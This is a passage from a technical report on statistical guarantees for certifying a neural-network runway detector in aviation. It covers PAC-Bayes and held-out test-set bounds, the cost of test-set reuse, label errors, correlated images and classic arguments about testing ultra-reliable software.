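E_in(Q) and E_out(Q) are the average errors of networks drawn from Q. On the left, kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures the distance between two error rates. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate, so a small right-hand side keeps the unknown E_out(Q) close to the known E_in(Q). On the right, KL(Q ‖ Q₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. It replaces the VC dimension, but depends on what this network learned rather than on what the family could learn. The last term accounts for the chosen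 confidence level and grows very slowly with n.

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the developer chose the prior without using the n examples. The prior does not have to reflect anyone's beliefs, and a bad choice loosens the bound without making it invalid.

García-Pérez and colleagues also derive a version that is easier to read. If K is the whole right-hand side, then

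E_out ≤ E_in + K + √(2 × E_in × K)

When the network makes no training errors, the limit equals K and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. When it makes many, the square-root term dominates and the limit shrinks more slowly.

Zhou and colleagues' figure of 46% can be roughly reproduced from the network's size. That size, 6.23 KiB, is about 51,000 bits, or 35,000 nats. Dividing by the 60,000 training images gives 0.59. With no training errors, the exact KL inequality then limits the error to 1 − e^(−0.59), or 45%.

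A PAC-Bayes guarantee applies to a network that draws new weights from Q for every image, but an aircraft would carry one network with frozen weights. If the average error under Q is 1%, some networks in the distribution may have a much higher error, and the frozen one could be among them. Methods exist for transferring the guarantee to a single network, but they add a term to the bound.

### The first bounds below 100%

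In 2001 Langford and Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended the idea to networks with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights. They trained each network in the normal way on their two-class version of MNIST, then searched for a distribution around the trained weights that made the bound as small as possible. The randomized networks, whose weights are drawn from this distribution, misclassified 3.2% to 3.5% of new images. The bounds, at 96.5% confidence, ranged from 16% to 22%. These were several times the measured error, but nobody had previously published a bound below 100% for networks with more weights than training examples.

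Zhou and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet. Their pruned network was wrong on about 40% of validation images, and the bound on the compressed network's error was 96.5%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, lowered the ImageNet bound to 94.1%. On MNIST they compressed the network to 0.38 KB and lowered the bound from 46% to 11.55%. They also reported the first CIFAR-10 bounds below 100% with priors that used no data; the best was about 58%. Three years later, García-Pérez and colleagues made a similar claim to be first on CIFAR-10.

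Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues obtained bounds much closer to the measured error in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). On MNIST, a network with about 1.4% error had a bound of about 2.3%. They aimed for what they call self-certified learning, in which one data set both trains the network and certifies it, so the developer doesn't need to hold out a test set. But they got their best priors by training on one part of the data, and calculated the bound on the rest.

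On harder tasks, this arrangement amounts to ordinary testing. García-Pérez and colleagues object that on CIFAR-10 the posterior hardly moves from the prior, so the method is equivalent to splitting the data into training and test sets, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. For example, in their PAC-Bayes experiment on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained the network on 60% or 70% of the training data before calculating the bound on other examples. The KL term was only 1.62, compared with more than 5,000 for Dziugaite and Roy, which shows that almost all the learning had taken place before the bound was calculated.

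The tightest results of 2026 also rely on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a simpler substitute network and add a limit on how often it disagrees with the original. They measure that disagreement on unlabelled images kept out of training. Their best bounds are 1.79% for an MNIST network with 0.5% error and 17.36% for a CIFAR-10 network with 5.8% error. In both cases they trained the substitute on a random part of the data and tested it on the rest. When they used a compressed substitute instead, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 35%.

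Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train the network five extra times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the data. The last hidden layer of each network represents an image as a list of numbers, and a rule uses these lists to give each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours. On the left-out images, they measure how often the rule is wrong and how often it disagrees with the network. They then use unlabelled images to measure how often the five networks disagree with the final one, which is trained on all the data. The final network can only be wrong about an image if at least one of these three things happens, so adding the upper limits on their rates gives an upper limit on its error rate.

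The bound was 12.4% for a CIFAR-10 network with 4.3% error. It applies to the frozen network, as a certification project would need. When Göring and colleagues took the representation from a large network trained on other images, the neighbour rule alone had an error of 0.9% and a bound of 1.4%. On ImageNet, the error was 20.9% and the bound was 23.1%. They place their proof in the tradition of held-out testing, and it uses no measure of the network's complexity.

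| Work | Task | Measured error | Bound | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 3.2–3.5% | 16–22% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | about 1% | 46% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | about 40% | 96.5% | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | No |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Prior trained on separate data |
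| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues, borrowed representation | ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% | Yes |

### How far this is from avionics rates

In this literature, a bound counts as non-vacuous if it is below 100%, or sometimes only if it is better than guessing. An aircraft safety assessment needs a much lower bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality shows how large this gap is, because its bound has a minimum value that no training method can reduce.

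Suppose a network makes no errors on a million independent images, the confidence is 95%, and the network learned nothing from these images beyond its prior, so the KL term is zero. The right-hand side is then ln(40,000) divided by a million, and the limit on the error is about 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ per image. This is the best possible case, and it could arise only if the prior already contained a perfect detector, trained on other data, and the million images were used only to test it.

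Training the network on the million images raises the limit on its error rate. With a KL term of about 5,100, as in Dziugaite and Roy's smallest bound, the limit is 0.5%. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ again would take more than 500 million independent images without a single error, even for a network that only tells low digits from high ones. That is far fewer than the 2.7 × 10¹⁷ images that the VC formula requires, but still far more than any collection of runway approaches contains.

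Less ambitious limits look easier to achieve. The detector in the earlier example had an in-sample error of 0.4% and needed an upper limit of 1% on its out-of-sample error, at 99% confidence. With a million independent images, the inequality gives this limit if the KL term is below about 2,340, which corresponds to a compressed size of roughly 420 bytes. Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network for handwritten digits to 0.38 KB, but a network that finds runways in all weathers presumably has to learn more than one that recognizes digits.

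### Whether better bounds will come

Some theorists doubt that uniform convergence can supply the sharper bounds that EASA considers possible. Their case begins with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), who found that standard image networks can reach almost zero training error on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even when the labels are random. With two equally common classes and random labels, the true error is 50% and the training error is about zero. A bound on the gap between them that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples must therefore be at least about 50%. The same bound applies when the labels are real, because it does not depend on the labels.

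This makes VC bounds useless for large networks, but not bounds that depend on what the network learned. When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, the KL term rose from about 5,100 to 201,000 and the bound exceeded 100%, so their method distinguished learning from memorizing.

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter narrowed the union further, to only the networks that training produces on typical data. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, in a thousand dimensions, a point lies on. It did well on new points. They then moved every training point to the matching place on the other sphere and changed its label. The moved points look like an ordinary fresh sample, yet the network got nearly all of them wrong. Uniform convergence has to bound the gap for every pair of such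 a network and a typical data set, including this pair, so the bound must be close to 100%.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2020) reply that the trained network need not belong to the family that the union covers. One can apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute and separately bound the difference between the substitute and the network. This is a fair answer to the theoretical objection, and Bazinet and colleagues show that the strategy can produce usable numbers. But they bound the difference with data held out from training, which gives up much of the original attraction for certification.

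A regulator needs to know only that the bound is true and small enough, not why networks generalize. But the argument is relevant to how long an applicant should wait for a usable bound. Almost a decade of work has lowered the bounds for MNIST from 46% to around 2%, mostly by shifting the learning to data that doesn't add to the bound's complexity term. Little in that record suggests that a complexity bound for an image network will soon approach 10⁻⁵.

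### What a complexity bound is still good for

An applicant could report a complexity bound under LM-04 and state that it is too loose to demonstrate the required failure rate. The bound would then have little value as a probability, but the developer could still learn something from calculating it before testing.

The clearest use of these bounds is to detect memorization. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels, then gradually removed weights. All the networks kept their accuracy with half their weights removed, but beyond that point those trained on more random labels lost accuracy sooner. A developer could compare candidate runway detectors in this way using only the training data. Finding a bad candidate before testing may also save the developer from needing a new test set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also consider their bounds promising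 for choosing between models. Norm-based bounds are poorly suited to this because some of them get worse as the real error falls, as Bazinet and colleagues note.

The bounds are also usable for very small models. A rule that compares a weighted sum of ten numerical inputs with a threshold has a VC dimension of 11. With a million independent examples, the textbook formula limits its generalization gap to about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the rule makes no training errors, the sharper formula limits its error to about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per input, which might be enough for a function with only minor failure conditions.

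## Bounds computed from a held-out test set

A bound computed from the images that shaped a network needs a complexity term. Developers can avoid this term by holding some images back until the network is finished. Suppose engineers freeze the runway detector's weights and then run it on n fresh, independent images from the operating distribution. The detector has the same probability E_out of failing on each image, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. This holds regardless of how many weights the network has or how the engineers arrived at them.

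Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, describes the test-set bound as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a model before knowing the test examples, and the verifier then uses the number of mistakes to judge how much the model has learned. The only other requirement is that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which Langford calls the one assumption that nobody can verify.

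### Three formulas

If the detector fails on r of the n test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out ≤ r/n + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

The bound holds for any score between 0 and 1, including a distance in pixels rescaled to that range. But the formula always allows for the random variation in the results of a detector that fails half the time, which is far more than that of a detector that fails once in 100,000 images.

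For pass-or-fail scores there is an exact calculation, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For any candidate error rate p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing r failures or fewer in n images. This probability falls as p rises, and the upper limit on E_out is the p at which it reaches δ:

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ, summed from j = 0 to r

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. Any error rate above the limit would have produced such a good result with a probability below δ. With no failures the left side is just (1 − p)^n, which leads to a simple rule for the number of images:

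n = ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/p images without a failure.

Langford calls the exact limit essentially perfectly tight, so no other formula could give a much tighter limit from the same test results. Langford also warns against the common practice of adding two standard deviations to the measured error. If the model makes no mistakes on 100 test images, the measured standard deviation is zero, so this method gives an error limit of zero.

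The detector in the earlier example needed an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate, at 99% confidence. If it fails on 6 of 1,500 independent images, or 0.4%, the exact binomial limit is 0.97%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 64,000 images to establish the 1% limit at the same observed failure rate. The PAC-Bayes bound required a million images and a network that fits into about 420 bytes.

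At an error rate of 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence, the two formulas are much further apart:

| Formula | Failures seen | Independent images needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 | 15 billion | 0 |
| Exact | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | 474,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact | 2 | 630,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact | 10 | 1.7 million | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The smallest test needs the least data, but a good detector is most likely to fail it. If the detector's true error rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 images without a failure, compared with a 76% chance of failing at most ten times on 1.7 million images.

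The developer also has to choose the test size beforehand. Suppose a team plans for 300,000 images, extends the test to 474,000 if it sees a failure, and extends it again to 630,000 if there are still too many failures. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9%.

All these figures count independent images. Converting them into flight hours, with frames that resemble their neighbours, makes the task much harder.

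### The bound in EASA's reference

For bounds that do not depend on complexity, EASA refers applicants to *Generalization in Deep Learning* by Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017). Their formula covers a whole set of k candidate models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

E_out ≤ E_held + 2C × ln(k/δ) / (3n) + √[2γ² × ln(k/δ) / n]

E_held is the model's average score on n held-out examples. C is an upper limit on how far a single example's score can lie from E_out, and γ² is an upper limit on the variance of the score. The set of models may depend on the training data in any way, but not on the held-out data. For example, it could contain the network as it stood after each pass through the training images, provided it got at least 99.5% of them right at that point.

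Kawaguchi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 held-out images, a δ of 10% and a billion candidate models. With C and γ² both set to 1, the worst case they consider, the bound is the held-out error plus 6.94 percentage points. Reducing γ² to 0.05² lowers the added term to 0.49 points.

The second margin needs more care than the first because it assumes much of what the test is meant to show. For a pass-or-fail score, the variance is E_out × (1 − E_out), so a γ of 0.05 means that every candidate's error is at most about 0.25%. Without that assumption, the variance still cannot exceed 1/4, and this limit alone lowers the margin from 6.94 to about 3.5 points.

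For rare failures, the exact calculation is still better. For a single model, a target of 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 960,000 images without a failure, even if the applicant assumes a variance of 10⁻⁵. That is about three times as many as the exact rule requires. The formula is more useful for scores that are not simply pass or fail.

### The price of using a test set again

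If a developer runs k finished detectors on the same test images and keeps the best, the union bound gives each detector δ/k of the permitted risk, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, a failure-free test needs 300,000 images for one detector, 530,000 for ten and 990,000 for a thousand. A team that tests its network before and after converting it for the aircraft's hardware, and could use either version, should set k = 2.

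This small penalty applies only if the developer fixes the list of detectors without looking at the test results. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that k must otherwise count every model the search could have reached, not only those it visited.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how misleading a held-out score can be after an adaptive search. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on fresh examples. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was strong enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples and about 50%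 on fresh ones. An engineer who put the held-out score into the exact formula would have claimed, with 95% confidence, an error of at most about 38%, when the true error was 50%.

The held-out data influenced the result through thousands of small checks that each look like good practice, although the network was never trained directly on those data.

Dwork and colleagues also calculate how much the bound weakens when the feedback is short. If the developer learns b bits about the test set, there are at most 2^b possible feedback messages, so the developer could have reached at most 2^b final models. Each bit then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to ln(1/δ). At a target of 10⁻⁵, one more yes-or-no answer requires about 69,000 more failure-free images.

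Reusing the test set loosens the bound less if engineers learn only whether each detector passed or failed, and stop at the first pass. Each new attempt then follows only failures, so the sequence of detectors can be treated as fixed in advance, and the bound for k attempts contains ln(k/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

Engineers usually want to see the failures, however. Suppose the detector fails on three of 300,000 images, and the engineers adjust the training until it handles those three. The next run may be perfect although the detector is hardly better on any other image. EASA warns that another round of development may invalidate the test set. A list of three images out of 300,000 contains about 52 bits, so correcting the bound for it would take some 3.6 million additional images. A new test set of 300,000 would be far cheaper.

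Some methods allow safe reuse of a held-out set. Dwork and colleagues put the set behind an algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares each model's average score on the training and held-out sets. If the two scores are close, the developer gets back only the training score. Otherwise, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added, which counts toward a fixed limit. On the random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. But its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, and the amount of data required for the proof grows with the inverse square of the permitted inaccuracy. An inaccuracy of 10⁻⁵ would require tens of trillions of images.

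The right safeguard depends on how often the developer reuses the data. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reports that adding noise works well over many rounds, while specialized methods such as splitting the data are better for a few rounds. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the worst case any method without random noise fails after roughly n questions to a set of n examples, while methods with noise can answer about n². A certification project should need only a few rounds, so a sealed test set for each round is the natural choice.

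Ordinary reuse of a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting to test data. That finding is reassuring for errors of several percent, but it provides little evidence about a test in which three images decide the outcome.

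### What δ means for a safety case

A safety assessment includes a probability of failure but has no place for the probability that this figure is wrong. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using a generalization bound to derive the probability of a hazard, then comparing that probability with the tolerable rate. The paper states the bound with its δ, the probability that the bound does not hold, but gives no rule for including δ in the hazard rate. EASA's nine steps also lack such a rule.

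A cautious assessor adds δ to the limit, as in the earlier example, even though δ is not a failure rate. If a test supports an error of at most 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, δ is 5% and the sum is also about 5%, which is 500,000 times the limit.

The required number of failure-free images grows slowly as δ shrinks. Lowering δ from 5% to 10⁻⁹ raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 20.7, which makes the required sample about seven times larger. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, that means 2.1 million images instead of 300,000. If the limit and δ together must stay within 10⁻⁷, about 200 million images suffice, compared with 30 million for the limit alone at 95% confidence.

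Adding δ is too pessimistic for a failure-free test, because a detector whose error is c times the limit passes with probability δ^c. At 95% confidence, a detector with twice the permitted error passes about once in 400 attempts, and one with ten times the permitted error practically never passes. Whatever the true error, the probability that a detector passes a test of n images and then fails on the next image is at most about 1/(2.7n), or roughly one in a million for 300,000 images.

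This is some comfort, but it does not settle the matter for a regulator, who is concerned with the detectors that pass. How many of those are bad depends on the overall quality of the detectors companies submit, which the test data do not measure. If every submitted detector were twice as bad as permitted, every approved one would be too. Setting a small δ is the simpler way to guard against approving bad detectors.

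With δ at 10⁻⁹, a false limit is more likely to come from an error in the reasoning, code or assumptions than from bad luck with the data. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, can help catch errors in the reasoning. By 2019, programmers had used one of them, Coq, to check bounds for small networks that recognize handwritten digits, assuming two textbook inequalities without proof. For one network, the margin was 43 percentage points with 240,000 training images and 1.6 points with 40,000 test images, both at a δ of about 10⁻⁹. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) extends such work to a more general complexity bound in another proof assistant, Lean. A checked proof still depends on the data being independent and from the right distribution, which no proof assistant can confirm for a set of runway images.

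### Errors in the labels

A test measures how often the detector disagrees with the labels, which are corner positions that people marked. Langford's definition of true error allows for noisy labels, so the bound remains valid when some labels are wrong. The bound then applies to the rate of disagreement with the labels, which is not exactly the detector's failure rate.

If labelers badly misplace a corner in one image out of a thousand, even a perfect detector will appear to fail on 0.1% of images. That is a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁵, and further testing will not lower it. Engineers can recheck every image on which the detector and the label disagree, and correct the label where the detector was right. At these rates, there are few enough of these images to check by hand.

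This check cannot find images on which the detector and the label are wrong in the same way. If the people who label the images regularly mistake the start of the paved surface for the start of the runway, a detector trained on their labels will repeat the mistake and be scored as correct. EASA mentions labelling errors under objective LM-11 as a possible source of instability in training, but training can be stable even when the training and test labels share an error.

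The true error is at most the limit on disagreement plus the share of wrong labels. To show that this share is below 10⁻⁵, the developer would have to check about 300,000 labels, as many as the test itself uses, and find no errors. The check requires a source more reliable than the labels, such as surveyed runway coordinates combined with the camera's exact position.

### Bounds for each region of the ODD

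A limit on the average error is weaker for any one part of the operational design domain. If a part accounts for a share w of all images and the overall limit is p, the error in that part could be as high as p/w. With p at 10⁻⁵ and a low sun in 2% of images, the detector could fail on one low-sun image in 2,000 without exceeding the overall limit.

The developer can instead divide the ODD into regions and prove a limit for each. If all the limits are to hold together, the regions have to share δ, so m regions need ln(m/δ)/p failure-free images each. The logarithm is again a minor cost. The main one is that every region needs its own full sample:

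| Regions | Images per region | Images in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 600,000 | 12 million |
| 1,024 | 990,000 | 1 billion |

The last row is plausible because five conditions with four levels each, such as visibility, sun angle, distance, season and runway surface, make 1,024 combinations. The table is based on the assumption that the developer can deliberately collect images for each region. If images were instead sampled at random from service, collecting 600,000 from a region that supplies 0.1% of them would require 600 million images in total.

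In return, the developer can reuse the test results when the mix of operating conditions changes. The overall error is the sum of the regional errors, each multiplied by the region's share of the images. If an operator moves north and encounters a low sun more often, engineers can recalculate the overall limit with the new shares, without another test. The regional limits remain valid only if the mix of images within each region stays the same. Checking this is one part of showing that the data match the operating conditions.

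The applicant can also save data by setting looser limits for rare regions. A region with 1% of the images and an error of 10⁻⁴ adds only 10⁻⁶ to the average error. But this brings back part of the original problem, because a flight that spends its whole approach in such a region faces the higher error rate.

EASA also asks for tests under difficult conditions. Under LM-12, the applicant verifies across the whole ODD that small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the model's performance. Under LM-13, the applicant verifies that the model works in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. These tests include edge cases that engineers choose because they are difficult. They help find weaknesses, but their results should not be included when counting failures for a bound, because the images are not drawn at random from the operating distribution or from any region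 of it.

Reporting results by region also makes a test set unreliable after less reuse. Allouah and Duchi studied benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users weight these as they like. For a fixed number of criteria, the test data needed to track the best score grow only with the logarithm of the number of models. If the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the data needed can grow with the square root of the number of models. They also attacked four language model benchmarks, trying to rank first on the reused test data without being the best on held-out data. The attack succeeded in 95% of trials on average when the feedback included scores for separate tasks, and in 49% when it showed only new records in the total score. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. A cautious applicant would still withhold the final test's regional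 scores from the people who train the network, at least until no further training is planned.

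## How much independent flight experience the required failure rates demand

A runway detector that processes ten images a second can fail many times in each flight hour, but most of the images closely resemble the ones before them.

### From images to flight hours

Suppose each flight lasts one hour and ends with a 60-second approach, during which the runway detector processes ten images a second, or 600 in all. Suppose also that a single bad image is enough to cause the failure condition, because no filter removes it. If the condition is hazardous, the limit for a large airplane is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so the permitted error is

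10⁻⁷ / 600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image

Under the zero-failure rule, a test at 95% confidence then needs about 18 billion images without an error, or 30 million approaches at 600 images each. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025, so the developer would need film of every landing for about nine months at that level of traffic. For a catastrophic condition, where the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the film would have to cover 77 years.

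The number of approaches required doesn't depend on the frame rate. Doubling the frame rate to 20 images a second would halve the allowed failure probability per image, so the test would need twice as many images, but the same approaches would supply them.

Multiplying the error rate per image by 600 gives an upper bound on the chance of at least one bad image in an approach, even if the errors are correlated. If errors cluster, the limit per image is stricter than necessary. For example, if every approach that goes wrong contains 60 bad images, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per image is low enough. But clustering also weakens the evidence from a test, which is much more dangerous because it is easy to overlook.

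### Images that repeat one another

Because neighbouring images are nearly identical, a detector that misreads one will probably misread the next. A developer who ignored this could film at 1,000 images a second and collect the 18 billion images from 300,000 approaches instead of 30 million. This would satisfy the formula, although the extra images contain almost no new information.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They divide the sample size by a number called the design effect:

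1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same approach. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the detector fails on one image from an approach, given that it failed on another.

Suppose a developer has 120,000 images, 600 from each of 200 approaches, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 599 × 0.1, or about 61, so the images are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. If the detector makes no errors on them, the limit on its error rate is 1.5 × 10⁻³, whereas 120,000 independent images would support a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A higher frame rate adds little information, because at this correlation an approach can never be equivalent to more than ten independent images. If ρ is 1, all 120,000 images are equivalent to only 200 independent ones.

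The developer can't estimate the correlation ρ from a failure-free test, because the test contains no errors to compare. They could estimate it from an earlier, worse version of the detector, but the errors that remain after more training may cluster differently. The design effect describes the precision of an average, so using it in the zero-failure formula is only an approximation.

*Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) proves generalization bounds for sequences in which the dependence between two examples fades as the time between them grows. The proof cuts the sequence into blocks and uses alternate ones, which are far enough apart to be nearly independent. The number of blocks replaces the number of examples in the bound, and the remaining dependence between blocks uses up part of δ.

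This is mathematically sound but hard to use at the failure rates required in avionics. The remaining dependence counts once for every block, so with 30 million blocks and a δ of 5% it has to be below roughly one in a billion per block. Measuring a dependence that small would take at least as much data as the failure rate requires. The proof also assumes that the sequence's statistics stay the same over time, but the view from a cockpit changes with the seasons.

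### What to count

A simpler solution is to count approaches instead of images. Each approach passes if all its images are good and fails otherwise, so the correlation between its images no longer matters. Salako and Muhammad make a similar choice for a car's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). They count each of the monitor's decisions, not each camera sample, as one observation, and say even these observations are approximately independent at best.

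Approaches can also share a cause of failure, such as faded markings on one runway. Suppose the 30 million approaches are spread evenly over 1,000 runways, and the correlation between approaches to the same runway is 0.001. With 30,000 approaches per runway, the design effect is 31, so the data are equivalent to just under a million independent approaches. That supports a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly thirty times the limit. More footage from the same runways could not raise the equivalent number of independent approaches above a million.

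The choice of unit can change the conclusion completely. Suppose the 200 approaches above took place at 20 airports during one summer, without an error:

| Unit | Number observed | Upper limit on the share of units with a failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 120,000 | 0.0025% |
| Approach | 200 | 1.5% |
| Airport | 20 | 14% |
| Season | 1 | 95% |

All four rows describe the same test. If only random camera noise caused errors, images would be the right unit. If the state of the runway matters, the developer should count airports. The last row applies if the detector might fail throughout a snowy winter, since one summer of data gives practically no information about winter. The developer can't tell from the data which row applies without seeing failures and learning what they have in common. Engineers therefore have to argue for a unit from what they know about cameras, runways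 and weather, and a cautious regulator would ask for the largest unit within which failures could plausibly share a cause.

### The case against testing

Software engineers encountered these numbers long before anyone proposed to fly a neural network. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing flight-critical software would need. They worked at NASA, and their model is close to the one above. The software receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, so the chance of a failure within t hours is

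P = 1 − e^(−Ktp)

With ten inputs a second and a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the failure probability per input, p, must be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Software that just met this requirement would fail once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, six fixes reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. A team that retrains a network on its failures has the same difficulty, because each successful round of retraining makes the next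 failure rarer and so harder to find.

They also rejected redundancy as a way to avoid the testing, because the usual calculation assumes that separately written programs fail independently. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not include a single joint failure.

Butler and Finelli's argument has one exception: the required test may be short if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the test takes 16 days. Butler and Finelli saw no use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. A network that processes recorded images comes closer to the exception. A thousand processors that each handle a thousand images a second could process the 18 billion images in five hours. The developer would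 still have to fly to record the images and label each one with the right answer, and those would be the slow parts of the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate as something an assessor has degrees of belief about. For an assessor who starts with no information, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours with probability

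t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, an assessor would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

This approach has an advantage for a safety assessment because it gives a single probability with no separate δ. After ten million failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next hour is 10⁻⁷. But the approach replaces δ with an assumption about what the assessor believed beforehand, and critics can dispute any way of expressing ignorance.

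Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. A development method's good record doesn't help much, because even if the method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an assessor with no other information should still allow a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short. Removing faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, twelve times as much running time produced less than a fourfold increase in the mean time to failure. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Combining several kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them, but they did not expect it to be enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹.

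They did not consider the requirement absurd. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They suggested designing the system around the software so that no software has to be that reliable. As an example, they cited British nuclear guidance, which did not allow a safety case to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

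Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard then in force, which set no numerical error rates because no available method could support them with enough confidence. The standard relied on development assurance instead, but this gives weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional software.

Both arguments allow for testing at some levels. Butler and Finelli call rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour moderate reliability, and their objections concern stricter requirements. A network at level C might have to meet 10⁻⁵ on its own, which is well within the moderate range. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

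### Starting from prior confidence

An assessor usually has some prior knowledge, but must use it without adding beliefs that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

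Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the solution for self-driving cars. If the required limit is p and the test contains n miles without a failure, the least favourable beliefs put probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. A system that is only slightly too unreliable is the hardest bad system to expose. The confidence that the rate is below p is then at least

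θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 fatal events per hundred million miles in 2013. Under classical statistics, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

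The same formula gives these figures for the runway detector, with an engineering goal of one hundredth of the limit:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Failure-free approaches for 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free approaches for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 520,000 | 52 million |
| 50% | 300,000 | 30 million |
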